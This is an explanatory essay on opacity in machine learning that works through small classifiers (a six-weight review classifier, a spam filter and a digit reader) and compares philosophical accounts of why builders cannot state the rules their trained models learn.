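# Opacity in machine learning: do builders understand the categories their models produce?

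## How a machine classifier gets its categories

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to a category based on a description of the case. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary email, lenders use them to sort applicants by risk, and hospitals use them to flag scans that may show disease. Most classifiers are now made with machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of a person writing it. The classifier's builders, the people who design, train or tune it, may therefore be unable to say what the rule is. Philosophers and computer scientists use the word "opacity" for a person's lack of knowledge of how or why a system reaches its outputs.

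The older way to build a classifier is to write its rules by hand. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, gives the example of a rule that classifies a review as positive if it contains the word "love" without "don't" before it. Anyone can read such a rule, but it breaks easily. It would classify "I would love to have my evening back" as positive. Words in a text interact in so many ways that people struggle to write rules that work across many situations. Supervised learning instead starts from a set of examples already labeled with the right answer.

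### One review, six weights

Jurafsky and Martin teach with a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative using six numbers measured from the text, called input features. The program multiplies each feature by a weight, which sets how strongly that feature affects the result. A positive weight makes the feature evidence for the positive category, and a negative weight makes it evidence against. The program then adds up the products and a constant, called the bias, to get a score. Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression.

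The sample review is grudging. The reviewer finds the film hokey and the writing second-rate, but calls the cast great and the music a nice touch, and ends up wanting to dance. The weights below are invented for the lesson and stand in for those that training would produce.

| Input feature | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words from a list of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
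| Number of words from a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" (1 for yes, 0 for no) | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains an exclamation mark (1 or 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Natural logarithm of the length (66 words and punctuation marks) | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.933 |
| Bias | | | 0.1 |
| Score | | | 0.833 |

A standard formula, the sigmoid, turns the score z into a probability between 0 and 1: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Here a score of 0.833 becomes a probability of 0.70. This is above the threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero, so the classifier puts the review in the positive category.

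With six weights, anyone can work out by hand why the review counts as positive. The good and bad words together contribute −2.5, but the review's length raises the score above zero. Without the length row, the score would be −2.1. A review with the same entries in every other row but only twenty words long would score just below zero and count as negative.

### Where the weights come from

Training sets a classifier's weights, rather than a person entering them by hand. It begins with a collection of examples, each with a label, the category name that a person has usually given it. Jurafsky and Martin call these human labels "gold labels" because builders measure everything else against them.

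Training also needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The model gave the sample review a probability of 0.70 for "positive" and 0.30 for "negative", so the loss is 0.36 if the correct label is "positive" and 1.2 if it is "negative".

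An algorithm called gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, it computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. In logistic regression, the update for one example subtracts from each weight the product of three numbers: the learning rate (a step size that the builder picks), the value of that weight's feature, and the error, which is the predicted probability minus the correct answer (1 or 0).

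With only the first two features, 3 positive words and 2 negative ones, and both weights and the bias at zero, the score is zero and the probability is 0.5. The label is "positive", so the error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on positive words rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15, the weight on negative words by 0.10, and the bias by 0.05. When the model scores the same review again, the probability is about 0.67 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.40. But the model now also treats negative words as a sign of a good review. Jurafsky and Martin expect later examples, bad reviews full of negative words, to push that weight below zero. A trained weight is the result of a great many such updates, none of which involves a definition of a positive review.

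Builders can train, test and adjust a classifier without knowing the rule it has learned. Before training, they set some labelled examples aside. They use one portion, the development set, to compare versions and adjust settings such as the learning rate, and keep another, the test set, for a final check on cases that played no part in training. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) say that researchers usually accept and use the model if it does well on the test set, and change the settings and train again if it does badly.

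A good test score can also be misleading. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company that wants to find the 100 posts about its pies among a million posts. A classifier that always answers "not about pie" is right 99.99% of the time but finds none of them. Builders therefore also report precision (of the cases the model put in the category, the share that belong there) and recall (of the cases that belong there, the share the model found). Both still measure only agreement with the human labels.

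### Layers

A neural network consists of layers of similar units, called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces a score for each category. Without the nonlinear function, a network with many layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

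A toy example shows what the layers add. Suppose a classifier identifies complaints in reviews using two features: whether the text contains "not" and whether it contains "bad". A review with only "bad" is a complaint, and a review with only "not" usually is too ("not worth the ticket"). A review with both, as in "not bad", is mild praise, and a review with neither is assumed not to be a complaint. No single weighted sum can separate the complaints from the other reviews. The score must be at or below the threshold when neither word is present, and each word alone must push it above, so both weights must be positive. The two words together then push the score even higher, so "not bad" is misclassified as a complaint.

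Logicians call this pattern exclusive or, and lecture slides from Wellesley College give a solution with two units in a first layer. One unit adds the two inputs. The other adds them and subtracts 1, so after the ReLU step its output is 0 unless both words are present. The output unit subtracts twice the second value from the first. One word gives 1 − 0 = 1, both words give 2 − 2 = 0, and no words give 0. The second unit detects the pair of words, a category that appears nowhere in the labels.

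A person worked out the weights in that example, but in a real network training finds them. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) notes that builders can draw the starting values at random if they have no better information. A person also chose each input feature of the six-weight classifier because it seemed relevant to the question. According to Jurafsky and Martin, recent language systems avoid that work by learning useful features from the text during training. An image classifier commonly starts from pixel values, none of which is relevant to the question by itself.

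A builder can also use a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, by describing the categories in a prompt and asking for a label, without training anything new. According to the textbook, such a model often produces false statements and may be unable to explain why it picked the class it did.

### Three things called categories

Unlike supervised learning, clustering doesn't need labels. The notes for UOIT's *Machine Learning*, a Canadian university course, describe the data for clustering as raw features with no input/output pairs. In k-means, a common method, the builder chooses the number of groups. The algorithm places that many centre points among the cases, assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A shop that runs k-means on its sales records with the number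 set to five will get five groups of customers, numbered one to five. A name for one of these groups, such as "bargain hunters", comes from a person who has looked at its members.

People use the word "category" for the shop's groups, for "spam", and for what the paired-word unit detects, but these have different origins. "Spam" is an output label, which people choose before training. Group three is a cluster, which an algorithm forms from similarities between cases. The paired-word unit carries an internal feature, a pattern of activity inside a network that responds to some property of the input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the way such internal representations form during training as a kind of automated conceptual engineering. Builders seldom choose internal features, and most of these features never get a name. So builders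 can choose all of a model's output labels and still have chosen almost none of the categories it uses between input and output.

Even when builders choose the output labels, their choice only partly determines the categories, because a label doesn't supply the rule for assigning cases to it. The intended category is the one the builders meant the model to recognise. The learned category is the set of cases the trained model groups together, along with the rule it uses to group them. In the review example, both categories are called "positive", but the intended category is praise, while the learned category is "score above zero", which includes some lukewarm reviews that happen to be long.

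Testing may not reveal the gap. If favourable reviews tend to be long in the training data, they will tend to be long in test data from the same website, so a model that relies on length will score well on both. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues more generally that an accurate scientific model may have picked up a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accident of its training data, and that tests on more data of the same kind may not distinguish these possibilities.

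### What it takes to understand a category

Whether a builder understands a learned category depends partly on what understanding is, which philosophers have not settled. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) holds that understanding something means having a compressed and accurate mental model of it, and that explaining, predicting and handling counterfactuals are signs of having one. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), understanding requires more than the ability to predict, and it comes in degrees. Kepler, for example, could derive the motions of the planets from ellipses and three laws, but he could not explain why the orbits were ellipses.

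Researchers closer to engineering prefer testable definitions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, counts people as understanding a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it. Stein and Raidl use a looser notion from the philosopher Johannes Lenhard, "pragmatic understanding", which means being able to foresee the general character of what will happen without exact calculation and to intervene successfully.

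A builder's abilities are easier to inspect than her mental model, so it is more useful to ask what she can do. She may be able to state the category's rule, or predict the model's answer on a new case. She may also be able to explain a particular decision by pointing to the properties of the case that produced it, or change the category to include or exclude the cases she intends.

With six weights a builder has all four abilities, since the table of weights is the rule and the rest is arithmetic. With a large network she can have some of them without the others. Suppose the builder of a spam filter with millions of weights hears that fake delivery notices are getting through. She collects ten thousand of them, labels them "spam" and trains the network again, and the complaints stop. She has changed the category on purpose, and she can predict with some confidence where the next fake notice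 will go. Then a customer asks why a genuine courier's invoice also went to the spam folder. She may have no answer, and she could not have written down the filter's rule before or after the change. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that her position is ordinary, since it states that developers need only design the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

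Seeing a model's rule does not guarantee that people will correct its mistakes either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. The model produced a price rather than a category, but it used the same kind of weighted sum. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the output, and the model used either two features or eight. Every version predicted the same price for a given apartment. In the first experiment, participants who saw a two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected these two prices less than those who could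 not.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted participants from how unusual the apartments were. When they added a note about the unusual layouts, the difference nearly disappeared. Professional builders might well do better than these participants. But to check whether a learned category matches the intended one, a builder has to notice unusual cases like these, and the ability to predict the model did not make participants good at noticing them.

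Builders choose the labels, the data and the training procedure. How far do they also understand and control the categories that result?

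## What opacity is, and to whom

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. A neural network used forty facts about the applicant to estimate a 0.38 probability that she would repay, and the bank lends only above 0.5. The applicant knows only that she was refused. The loan officer has seen the 0.38 and the cutoff. The builder, who trained the network on the bank's past loans, can open all of its files. None of the three can say why the network arrived at 0.38. But they lack different things, so a disclosure that helps the applicant may be useless to the builder, who already has all the files.

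*Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* (Greif) notes that "opacity" can refer to a fact about the network or about the people dealing with it. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. That suits the loan better, because the network is the same for all three people while their knowledge of it differs. Opacity also depends on the question being asked. The officer can say whether the score was too low, but not whether a longer work history would have raised it.

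### Secrecy, skill and scale

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. A bank may keep its model private because competitors could copy it or applicants could learn to game it. The second is technical illiteracy. Even if the bank handed over the code and the weights, an applicant who had never programmed would learn nothing from them. The third comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it has to work to be useful. Training adjusts a great many weights together until the errors are small, whereas people reason with a few named considerations, such as income or missed payments. Burrell attributes this third form to the mismatch between the two.

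A model can be secret without being complicated. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it because it is proprietary, but its documentation indicates that complexity is not the obstacle. In general, access and understanding are separate. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) models what information a person in a given role can get from a system, and deliberately leaves out whether she could understand it.

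The legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses the word more narrowly. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), he defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", which means that people don't understand something but somebody could change that. The bank's secrecy qualifies because the bank could publish the model. The applicant's lack of skill arguably qualifies too, because she could hire an expert. But if nobody can fix the mismatch, the builder's puzzlement over the 0.38 is not opacity in Pasquale's sense.

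*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a blog post on the history of the idea, points out that Burrell divides opacity into kinds without defining it. It also describes her mismatch form as a variant of a notion that Paul Humphreys had already introduced to philosophers of science.

### Knowing every relevant element

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines epistemic opacity in discussing simulations, programs that compute step by step how a model of some system behaves. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

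Under Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know all of its relevant elements, even if they are missing only one. He says that readers can easily construct definitions of partial and full opacity for themselves. Which elements are relevant can vary from person to person. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs and another finds too trivial to include. For a neural network, the relevant elements might be the individual multiplications, or they might include the rule those multiplications jointly carry out. Humphreys says only that the answer depends on the kind of process. He argues that the computations in most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

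Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, try to make both notions more exact. They treat a computation as an argument for its result, so that the relevant elements are the steps of a justification. To know the steps, a person must have access to them and be able to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. She can fail on either count. A program may discard its intermediate results before anyone sees them, or it may keep them in a log too long for anyone to check. (Their formal definition of ordinary opacity literally requires both failures at once, but their discussion treats either one as a way of not knowing the steps.)

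Prior knowledge shortens the checking. Someone who knows how a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) works can accept its result without examining its insides each time. If an engineer who knows the processor and the rest of the hardware writes a machine-code program that prints "hello world", its execution is not opaque to her, because she can justify every step.

Durán and Formanek also ask what "impossible" means in the definition of essential opacity. They settle for a common-sense reading, on which a process is essentially opaque if nobody could check it with the time, space and mental capacity that humans have. On that reading, most processes in computational science remain essentially opaque to us. If "impossible" meant logically impossible, the definition would apply to nothing, because there is no contradiction in a human checking a trillion steps. Appealing to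 human nature in a deeper sense would require an agreed account of that nature, and physical possibility depends on which physical theory one adopts.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, examines opacity that troubles skilled people, so she sets aside secrecy and lack of training. She distinguishes three forms of transparency, and a person can have any one of them without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data.

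Functional transparency can fail even when people write a program themselves. Creel discusses climate models, which scientists build from many smaller models of oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation. To make the parts work together, programmers add kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical motivation. With enough kludges, the model may no longer follow the algorithm it appears to follow. As an example of a failure of run transparency, *Contextual Trust* (2023) repeats Creel's case of cosmic rays that corrupt sensitive detector equipment, a fault that someone might find only with physical access to the hardware.

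Suppose a clerk at the bank typed the applicant's monthly income into the box for annual income. Anyone who sees the record of this run can spot the error and resubmit the application with the right figure, without knowing the network's rule. Creel's scheme is useful because it identifies which knowledge would solve a particular problem, even when full transparency isn't possible. She also disputes Humphreys's emphasis on speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast for a human to follow, but a person can examine it once it has finished.

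Creel notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. The builder chose gradient descent and can explain it, but she cannot state the rule it produced. Doboszewski and Elder summarise a similar distinction by the philosopher Florian Boge, between opacity about how a deep network learns and opacity about what it learns. They compare it with Anders Søgaard's distinction between not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and not knowing why training gave its weights their values.

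Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, call the training procedure transparent because students on a first machine learning course often have to program it. Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz, whom Doboszewski and Elder quote, hold that humans cannot follow the computations of training within a reasonable time. These claims are compatible, since the builder knows the general procedure but not why one run of it on the bank's loans produced these particular weights.

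### When the experts do not know either

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who can find out what a system does. Opacity is shallow when an institution could discover the reasons for a decision but tells the applicant only that the system has decided. In standard, or "black box", opacity, the institution's own experts do not know what the system does. In deep opacity, they cannot possibly know what it might do. Müller thinks that someone who asks why a bank refused her application wants a justification as well as a causal explanation.

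Müller quotes Burrell's remark that people who receive a classification rarely have any concrete sense of how or why it came about, and he calls this a special case of opacity. The remark fits shallow opacity, but Burrell's typology is broader than Müller's criticism suggests. Her mismatch form affects builders as well as recipients, so it is close to what Müller calls standard opacity.

Deep opacity concerns the data more than the network's rule. Müller gives the medical example of monitoring premature babies. Hospitals used readings such as heart activity and blood oxygen to trigger alarms or noted them at intervals, and discarded almost all the rest of the data. When researchers analysed the full stream, they found early signs of potentially fatal conditions, before any symptoms appeared. Nobody could have listed these patterns before the analysis. Similarly, the bank can describe what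 one method finds in its forty facts today, but not what a future method might find or what someone might learn by combining them with another database. The same would be true if the bank replaced its network with a six-weight formula.

### The refused loan under each scheme

In the table, "disclosure" means the bank hands over everything it holds: the code, the weights, the training data and the record of this decision.

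| Kind of opacity | Who lacks what | Would disclosure supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate secrecy | The applicant lacks the model and the record, which the bank withholds | Yes |
| Technical illiteracy | The applicant, and probably the officer, lack the skill to read the files | No, but training or an expert would help |
| Mismatch with human reasoning | All three lack reasons in a form that people can use | No |
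| Remediable incomprehensibility | The applicant lacks whatever the bank or an expert could explain to her | Yes for secrets; the rest takes an explanation |
| Epistemic opacity | All three lack at least one relevant element | In part, depending on which elements count as relevant |
| Essential epistemic opacity | Every human lacks the elements that no human could know | No |
| Inaccessible or unsurveyable justification | The applicant lacks access to the steps; anyone may lack the time to check them | It supplies the access but not the time |
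| Lack of functional transparency | All three lack the rule that separates good risks from bad | No |
| Lack of structural transparency | All three lack an account of how the weights carry out that rule | No |
| Lack of run transparency | The applicant lacks the inputs and the record of her own case | Yes, if the bank kept them |
| Opacity about how the network learned | All three lack an account of why training ended in these weights | It supplies the procedure and the data, but not the account |
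| Opacity about what the network learned | All three lack a description of the patterns it relies on | No |
| Shallow opacity | The applicant lacks facts that the bank has, such as the cutoff | Yes |
| Standard opacity | The builder lacks the reasons for the 0.38 | No |
| Deep opacity | Nobody knows what the data may yet reveal | No |

For the builder, the rows on the mismatch, the lack of functional transparency, opacity about what the network learned and standard opacity describe nearly the same gap, which is that she cannot state the rule behind the 0.38. The writers differ more over why she cannot state it and whether anyone ever could.

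### Every weight is visible

A network is a list of numbers that its builder can print, so it may seem odd to call it opaque to her. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, accepts that deep networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because all the weights are available to inspect and compute with. Duede and Davey call this sense "numerically trivial".

The weights let a person work out the network's output by hand. Suppose the bank's network has two layers of 100 units each between its 40 inputs and its single output. Leaving aside the biases, it has 40 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 14,100 weights. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each weight could work through the applicant's case in about 39 hours, roughly a working week. She would arrive at 0.38 and would have checked every step.

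The clerk still could not tell the applicant why. With a six-weight formula, she could see the effect of a longer work history from its single weight, which is the same for every applicant. In a network with nonlinear steps, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. In the complaint detector described earlier, for example, "bad" signals a complaint on its own but mild praise alongside "not". The clerk could change the work history and recalculate, but she would learn only the result for that one case, not which other applicants the network treats like this one or what they have in common.

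Duede replies to the objection by describing a trained network as a mathematical expression. In general, nobody can interpret that expression in terms of the thing it models and so understand how its parts contribute to the output. He borrows three terms from the philosopher John Zerilli. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, intelligible to the extent that a person can make sense of the relationships between its elements, and fathomable to the extent that a person can immediately grasp how it gets from features to outputs. A collection of several hundred decision trees is intelligible, since each branch is a test that a person can read, but nobody can grasp the whole collection at once. The bank's network is tractable but hardly intelligible or fathomable.

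The definitions also classify the clerk's week differently. She has access to every step of the arithmetic and has surveyed them all, so if the arithmetic is the justification, the process is not opaque to her in Durán and Formanek's sense. It is functionally opaque in Creel's sense, because she cannot state the rule. Under Humphreys's definition, whether it is opaque depends on whether the rule counts as a relevant element.

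Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1977 computer proof shows the reverse. It established that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. According to Duede and Davey, a computer ran continuously for more than a month to check 1,834 graphs, and no human has ever been able to check the result without a machine. But Appel and Haken could in principle say at any point what the program was doing, because it did what they would have done themselves, only faster. Duede and Davey therefore count it as transparent in both its algorithm and its code. If a trained network had checked the same graphs, its users might have known which graph it was working on, but in general not how it was reaching its answer.

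A defender of the objection could go further and argue that the 14,100 weights are the rule, and that no shorter statement of it exists. The builder would then lack no facts, only the ability to hold the rule in her head. This may be true of some networks, but it would not help the applicant, and the builder would still have to run the network to find out whom it refuses.

### Can anyone remove it?

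The schemes conflict most over whether any opacity is permanent. Pasquale's definition rules out permanent opacity, because he reserves the word for what somebody can fix. Julian Newman argues for a similar position on software. He regards opacity as a symptom of poor engineering, because well-designed programs consist of modules that people can check and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one component from people working on another. Newman's argument is even weaker for the bank's network, because no engineer designed its hidden units as modules.

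Humphreys ties essential opacity to human nature, but it need not be permanent. He says that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to solve by brute computation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. The opacity is essential in the sense that humans cannot follow a particular computation, but they may find another way to reach the same answer. The bank could likewise switch to a model with six weights. The builder could state that model's rule, but the rule would not explain what the old network did.

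Humphreys was more pessimistic in his later work on machine learning. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes Humphreys's idea of "representational opacity", in which a deep network constructs its own internal representations and scientists often cannot translate them into the terms of their field. Ratti accepts much of this but argues that control comes in degrees, and that scientists keep meaningful control over other components of a machine learning system. Creel also accepts that some opacity cannot be eliminated, but objects to abandoning the search for transparency because partial knowledge of the right kind can expose errors.

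Müller is less clear about whether opacity can be removed. He says that standard opacity concerns what experts can know "even after research", which suggests that it may last, but a page later he contrasts deep opacity with cases that an expert analyst can overcome. Only deep opacity is clearly unremovable on his account, and even there he describes ways to avoid the problem by never collecting identifiable data. In one, a coin toss decides whether each respondent answers truthfully or at random. With enough respondents, researchers can still estimate the overall figures without holding a file of individuals' true answers. A lender could not use this method to assess a loan application, because it needs facts about the applicant.

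Durán and Formanek think essential opacity is acceptable because a researcher may justifiably believe a result she cannot survey if the process behind it is reliable. She can judge its reliability from outside by testing the program, checking that its results hold up when the assumptions change, and drawing on its track record and on expert knowledge. Durán's later *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. Doboszewski and Elder apply similar reasoning to images of black holes. They argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method, but only where other methods provide independent checks on its results.

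How much opacity matters also depends on what people do with the output. Duede describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They analysed the network to find the three properties that mattered most to its accuracy, then used these to form a conjecture. The network's opacity did no harm because they had to justify the conjecture by other means. By contrast, the bank uses its network's output as the decision itself.

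Independent checks are also scarce for a system that filters. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider detect 600 million particle collisions each second and keep about 100. Creel reports that some of them called leaving this choice to a less transparent algorithm "a nightmare". Similarly, the bank can compare the network's estimates with what happened to the people it lent to, but an applicant it refuses never gets the chance to repay. The bank learns little about such applicants unless it lends to some low scorers anyway or finds out how they fared with other lenders.

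## How training makes a classifier hard to understand

A builder who can print every weight in her classifier may still be unable to state the rule it follows. The difficulty comes partly from the finished model and partly from the process that produced it. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell works through two classifiers small enough to show how the model itself contributes to the difficulty.

### A digit reader and a spam filter

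The digit reader takes an image of 8 by 8 pixels and decides which handwritten digit it shows, using a layer of 25 hidden units between the pixels and the answer. After training, each unit has a pattern of stronger and weaker weights spread over the 64 pixels, and the patterns don't look like parts of digits. No unit detects loops or curved strokes, the features a person would mention when explaining how to recognise a 6. Gradient descent adjusts the weights only to lower the loss, and a blotchy pattern can do that as well as a loop-shaped one.

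A second training run gives different weights because the starting values are random, but the new classifier may still sort digits the same way. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged, and 25 units can be arranged in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ different orders. The builder therefore learns very little by comparing two runs weight by weight.

Like the six-weight review classifier, the spam filter computes a weighted sum, without hidden units. It has one weight for each of the 1,899 words in its vocabulary. "Our" has a weight of 0.50 and "click" has 0.46. "Nigeria", which many people would name first if asked about email scams, has a weight of about zero. When Burrell took the money and the word "please" out of one scam email, the filter's verdict changed from spam to not spam. A human reader would still have recognised the scam, because people identify such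 emails by their genre, in which a stranger has a fortune and needs help to move it. The filter can't detect that story, since it ignores even the order of the words.

### Why a ranked word list is not a reason

The spam filter's classification of a particular email can be hard to explain, even though the filter just adds up the weights of the words in it. The builder can sort the 1,899 words by weight and read the top of the list, but that ranking is the same for every email. A given email may contain few of the top words and get its score from dozens of small weights.

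Suppose the threshold is zero and an email contains "our" and "click", which together contribute 0.96, while its other words and the filter's constant contribute −0.90 (an invented figure). The score is 0.06, so the filter classifies the email as spam. Removing "our" would have let it through, and so would removing "click" or any other word with a weight above 0.06. If ten words have such weights, each was necessary for the email to be classified as spam, but none would have been enough alone. Adding one word with a weight of −0.07 would also have let the email through.

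The weights are also hard to interpret one at a time, because training sets them together. If "click" and "here" nearly always occur in the same emails, a weight of 0.46 on one and zero on the other gives almost the same verdicts as 0.23 on each. The list doesn't show whether "Nigeria" has a weight of zero because the word was rare in the training emails, because it was just as common in honest ones, or because other words in the same scams had already supplied the evidence.

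Even a correct account of the arithmetic may not satisfy the person asking. Someone whose email was filtered out because it contained the word "our" will want to know why that word counts against it. The weight reflects only that "our" was more useful for identifying spam than legitimate mail in one collection of emails, and there may be no further explanation. Still, a spammer would find the list of weights very useful for predicting exactly how an edit will change the score.

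### Interactions, dimensions and mixtures

With one output for each digit, the digit reader has 64 × 25 + 25 × 10 = 1,850 weights, not counting biases. It is much harder to understand than the spam filter, which has slightly more weights, so the number of weights can't fully explain the difficulty.

In the digit reader, however, input features interact, as "not" and "bad" do in the complaint detector. Suppose a dark pixel adds 0.8 to the sum inside a ReLU unit, which turns negative sums into zero. If the other pixels bring the sum to −1, the dark pixel raises it to −0.2 and the unit's output remains zero. If the others bring it to zero, the same pixel raises the output to 0.8, so no single number describes the pixel's effect.

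A list of the interactions would be too long for a builder to read, because 1,899 words form 1,802,151 pairs and about 1.14 billion groups of three. Most of the groups would also occur too rarely in any collection of emails for her to check them.

Having many features makes a classifier hard to understand even if the features don't interact. With two features, the builder could plot each email on paper and draw the line between spam and the rest. With 1,899 features, each email is a point in 1,899 dimensions. She can plot two at a time, but two groups that are well separated in the full space may overlap in every such plot. The training examples also cover very little of the space. For example, if each pixel in an 8 by 8 image could only be black or white, there would be 2⁶⁴ possible images, or about 18 billion billion. A training set of several thousand contains almost none of them. For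 images unlike any in the training set, the classifier's answer depends on how the training procedure extends the pattern, which the builder did not specify.

Many methods also transform the features, so the model's dimensions are no longer those of the input. Principal component analysis, for example, replaces the original features with weighted sums of them that capture as much of the variation between cases as possible. One sum might begin 0.5 × "click" + 0.4 × "our" − 0.3 × "meeting" and go on for 1,899 terms. A weight on this sum applies to all of those words at once. The builder can still multiply everything out and recover one weight per word if every later step is also a weighted sum, but she generally can't if one of those steps is nonlinear.

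Other methods use the new dimensions without computing them explicitly. A kernel is a formula that measures how similar two cases would be if each were expanded to include products of its features. A spam filter with a suitable kernel works in a space with a dimension for each of the 1.8 million word pairs, but it computes only similarities between emails. It classifies each email using a weighted sum of its similarities to stored training emails, so there is no short table of word weights to rank. Neural networks mix their inputs again at every layer, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated concepts.

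### Learning opacity

All of these difficulties would remain however the weights had been produced. Stein and Raidl examine a separate problem, already raised by the refused loan, of understanding how training arrived at the weights. They call this learning opacity, and it covers both the exact path of the weights and broader features of training, such as how quickly it settles. They trace it to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems: sensitivity to initial conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to context.

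Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity to initial conditions with a formula from population biology, in which each generation's size is 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous generation's size. A starting size of 0.51 gives 0.530 in the tenth generation, while 0.52 gives 0.996. For neural networks, they attribute the sensitivity mainly to the initialisation strategy, the probability distribution from which the program draws the starting weights. They cite experiments in which Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio changed only the parameters of that distribution and saw test error differ by up to 12%. In another experiment, by Kaiming He and colleagues, a network learned its task with one strategy but not with another. Builders find such effects hard to foresee, and Stein and Raidl say that choosing a strategy is often guesswork.

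Feedback between weights is easiest to see in a network with only two weights in a row, a and b, whose output for an input of 1 is a × b. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step changes a by 0.1 × (1 − ab) × b and b by 0.1 × (1 − ab) × a. If a starts at 2 and b at 0, the first step raises b to 0.2 but doesn't change a, because b is zero. Because b is now nonzero, the second step raises a by 0.012, which affects the next change in b.

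With small steps, this run ends near a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. If both weights start at 0.1, both end at 1, and if both start at −0.1, both end at −1. All three networks give the right output, though their weights are quite different. If both weights start at zero, training never changes them.

In a real network, each update can depend on all the other weights in this way. Stein and Raidl suggest that this feedback may be why nobody has a workable theory of how the weights in realistic networks change in detail during training. Researchers instead run experiments and generalise from them, which brings the usual problems of statistical inference. Stein and Raidl cite several listed by Moritz Herrmann and colleagues: researchers favour experiments that make their own methods look good, concentrate on performance, leave central concepts vague, and use statistical tests whose assumptions rarely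 hold.

A network's context is its training data, and both the content and the order of the examples affect what it learns. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles, starting with the easier cases of squares, circles and equilateral triangles. How well it did on new shapes depended on when they switched to the harder set. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered one training image so slightly that a builder looking at it would not have seen the change, and the trained model reversed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

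### Is any of it irreducible?

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity "may be irreducible", because the three properties are fundamental to how these systems learn and removing them would change the learning itself. The premise is plausible, but it doesn't establish the conclusion, because people can come to understand a process that keeps all three properties. The two-weight network has feedback and depends on its starting point, yet people can work out its final weights. When the steps are very small, a² − b² stays constant during training. A start at (2, 0) fixes this quantity at 4, which together with ab = 1 determines both final weights.

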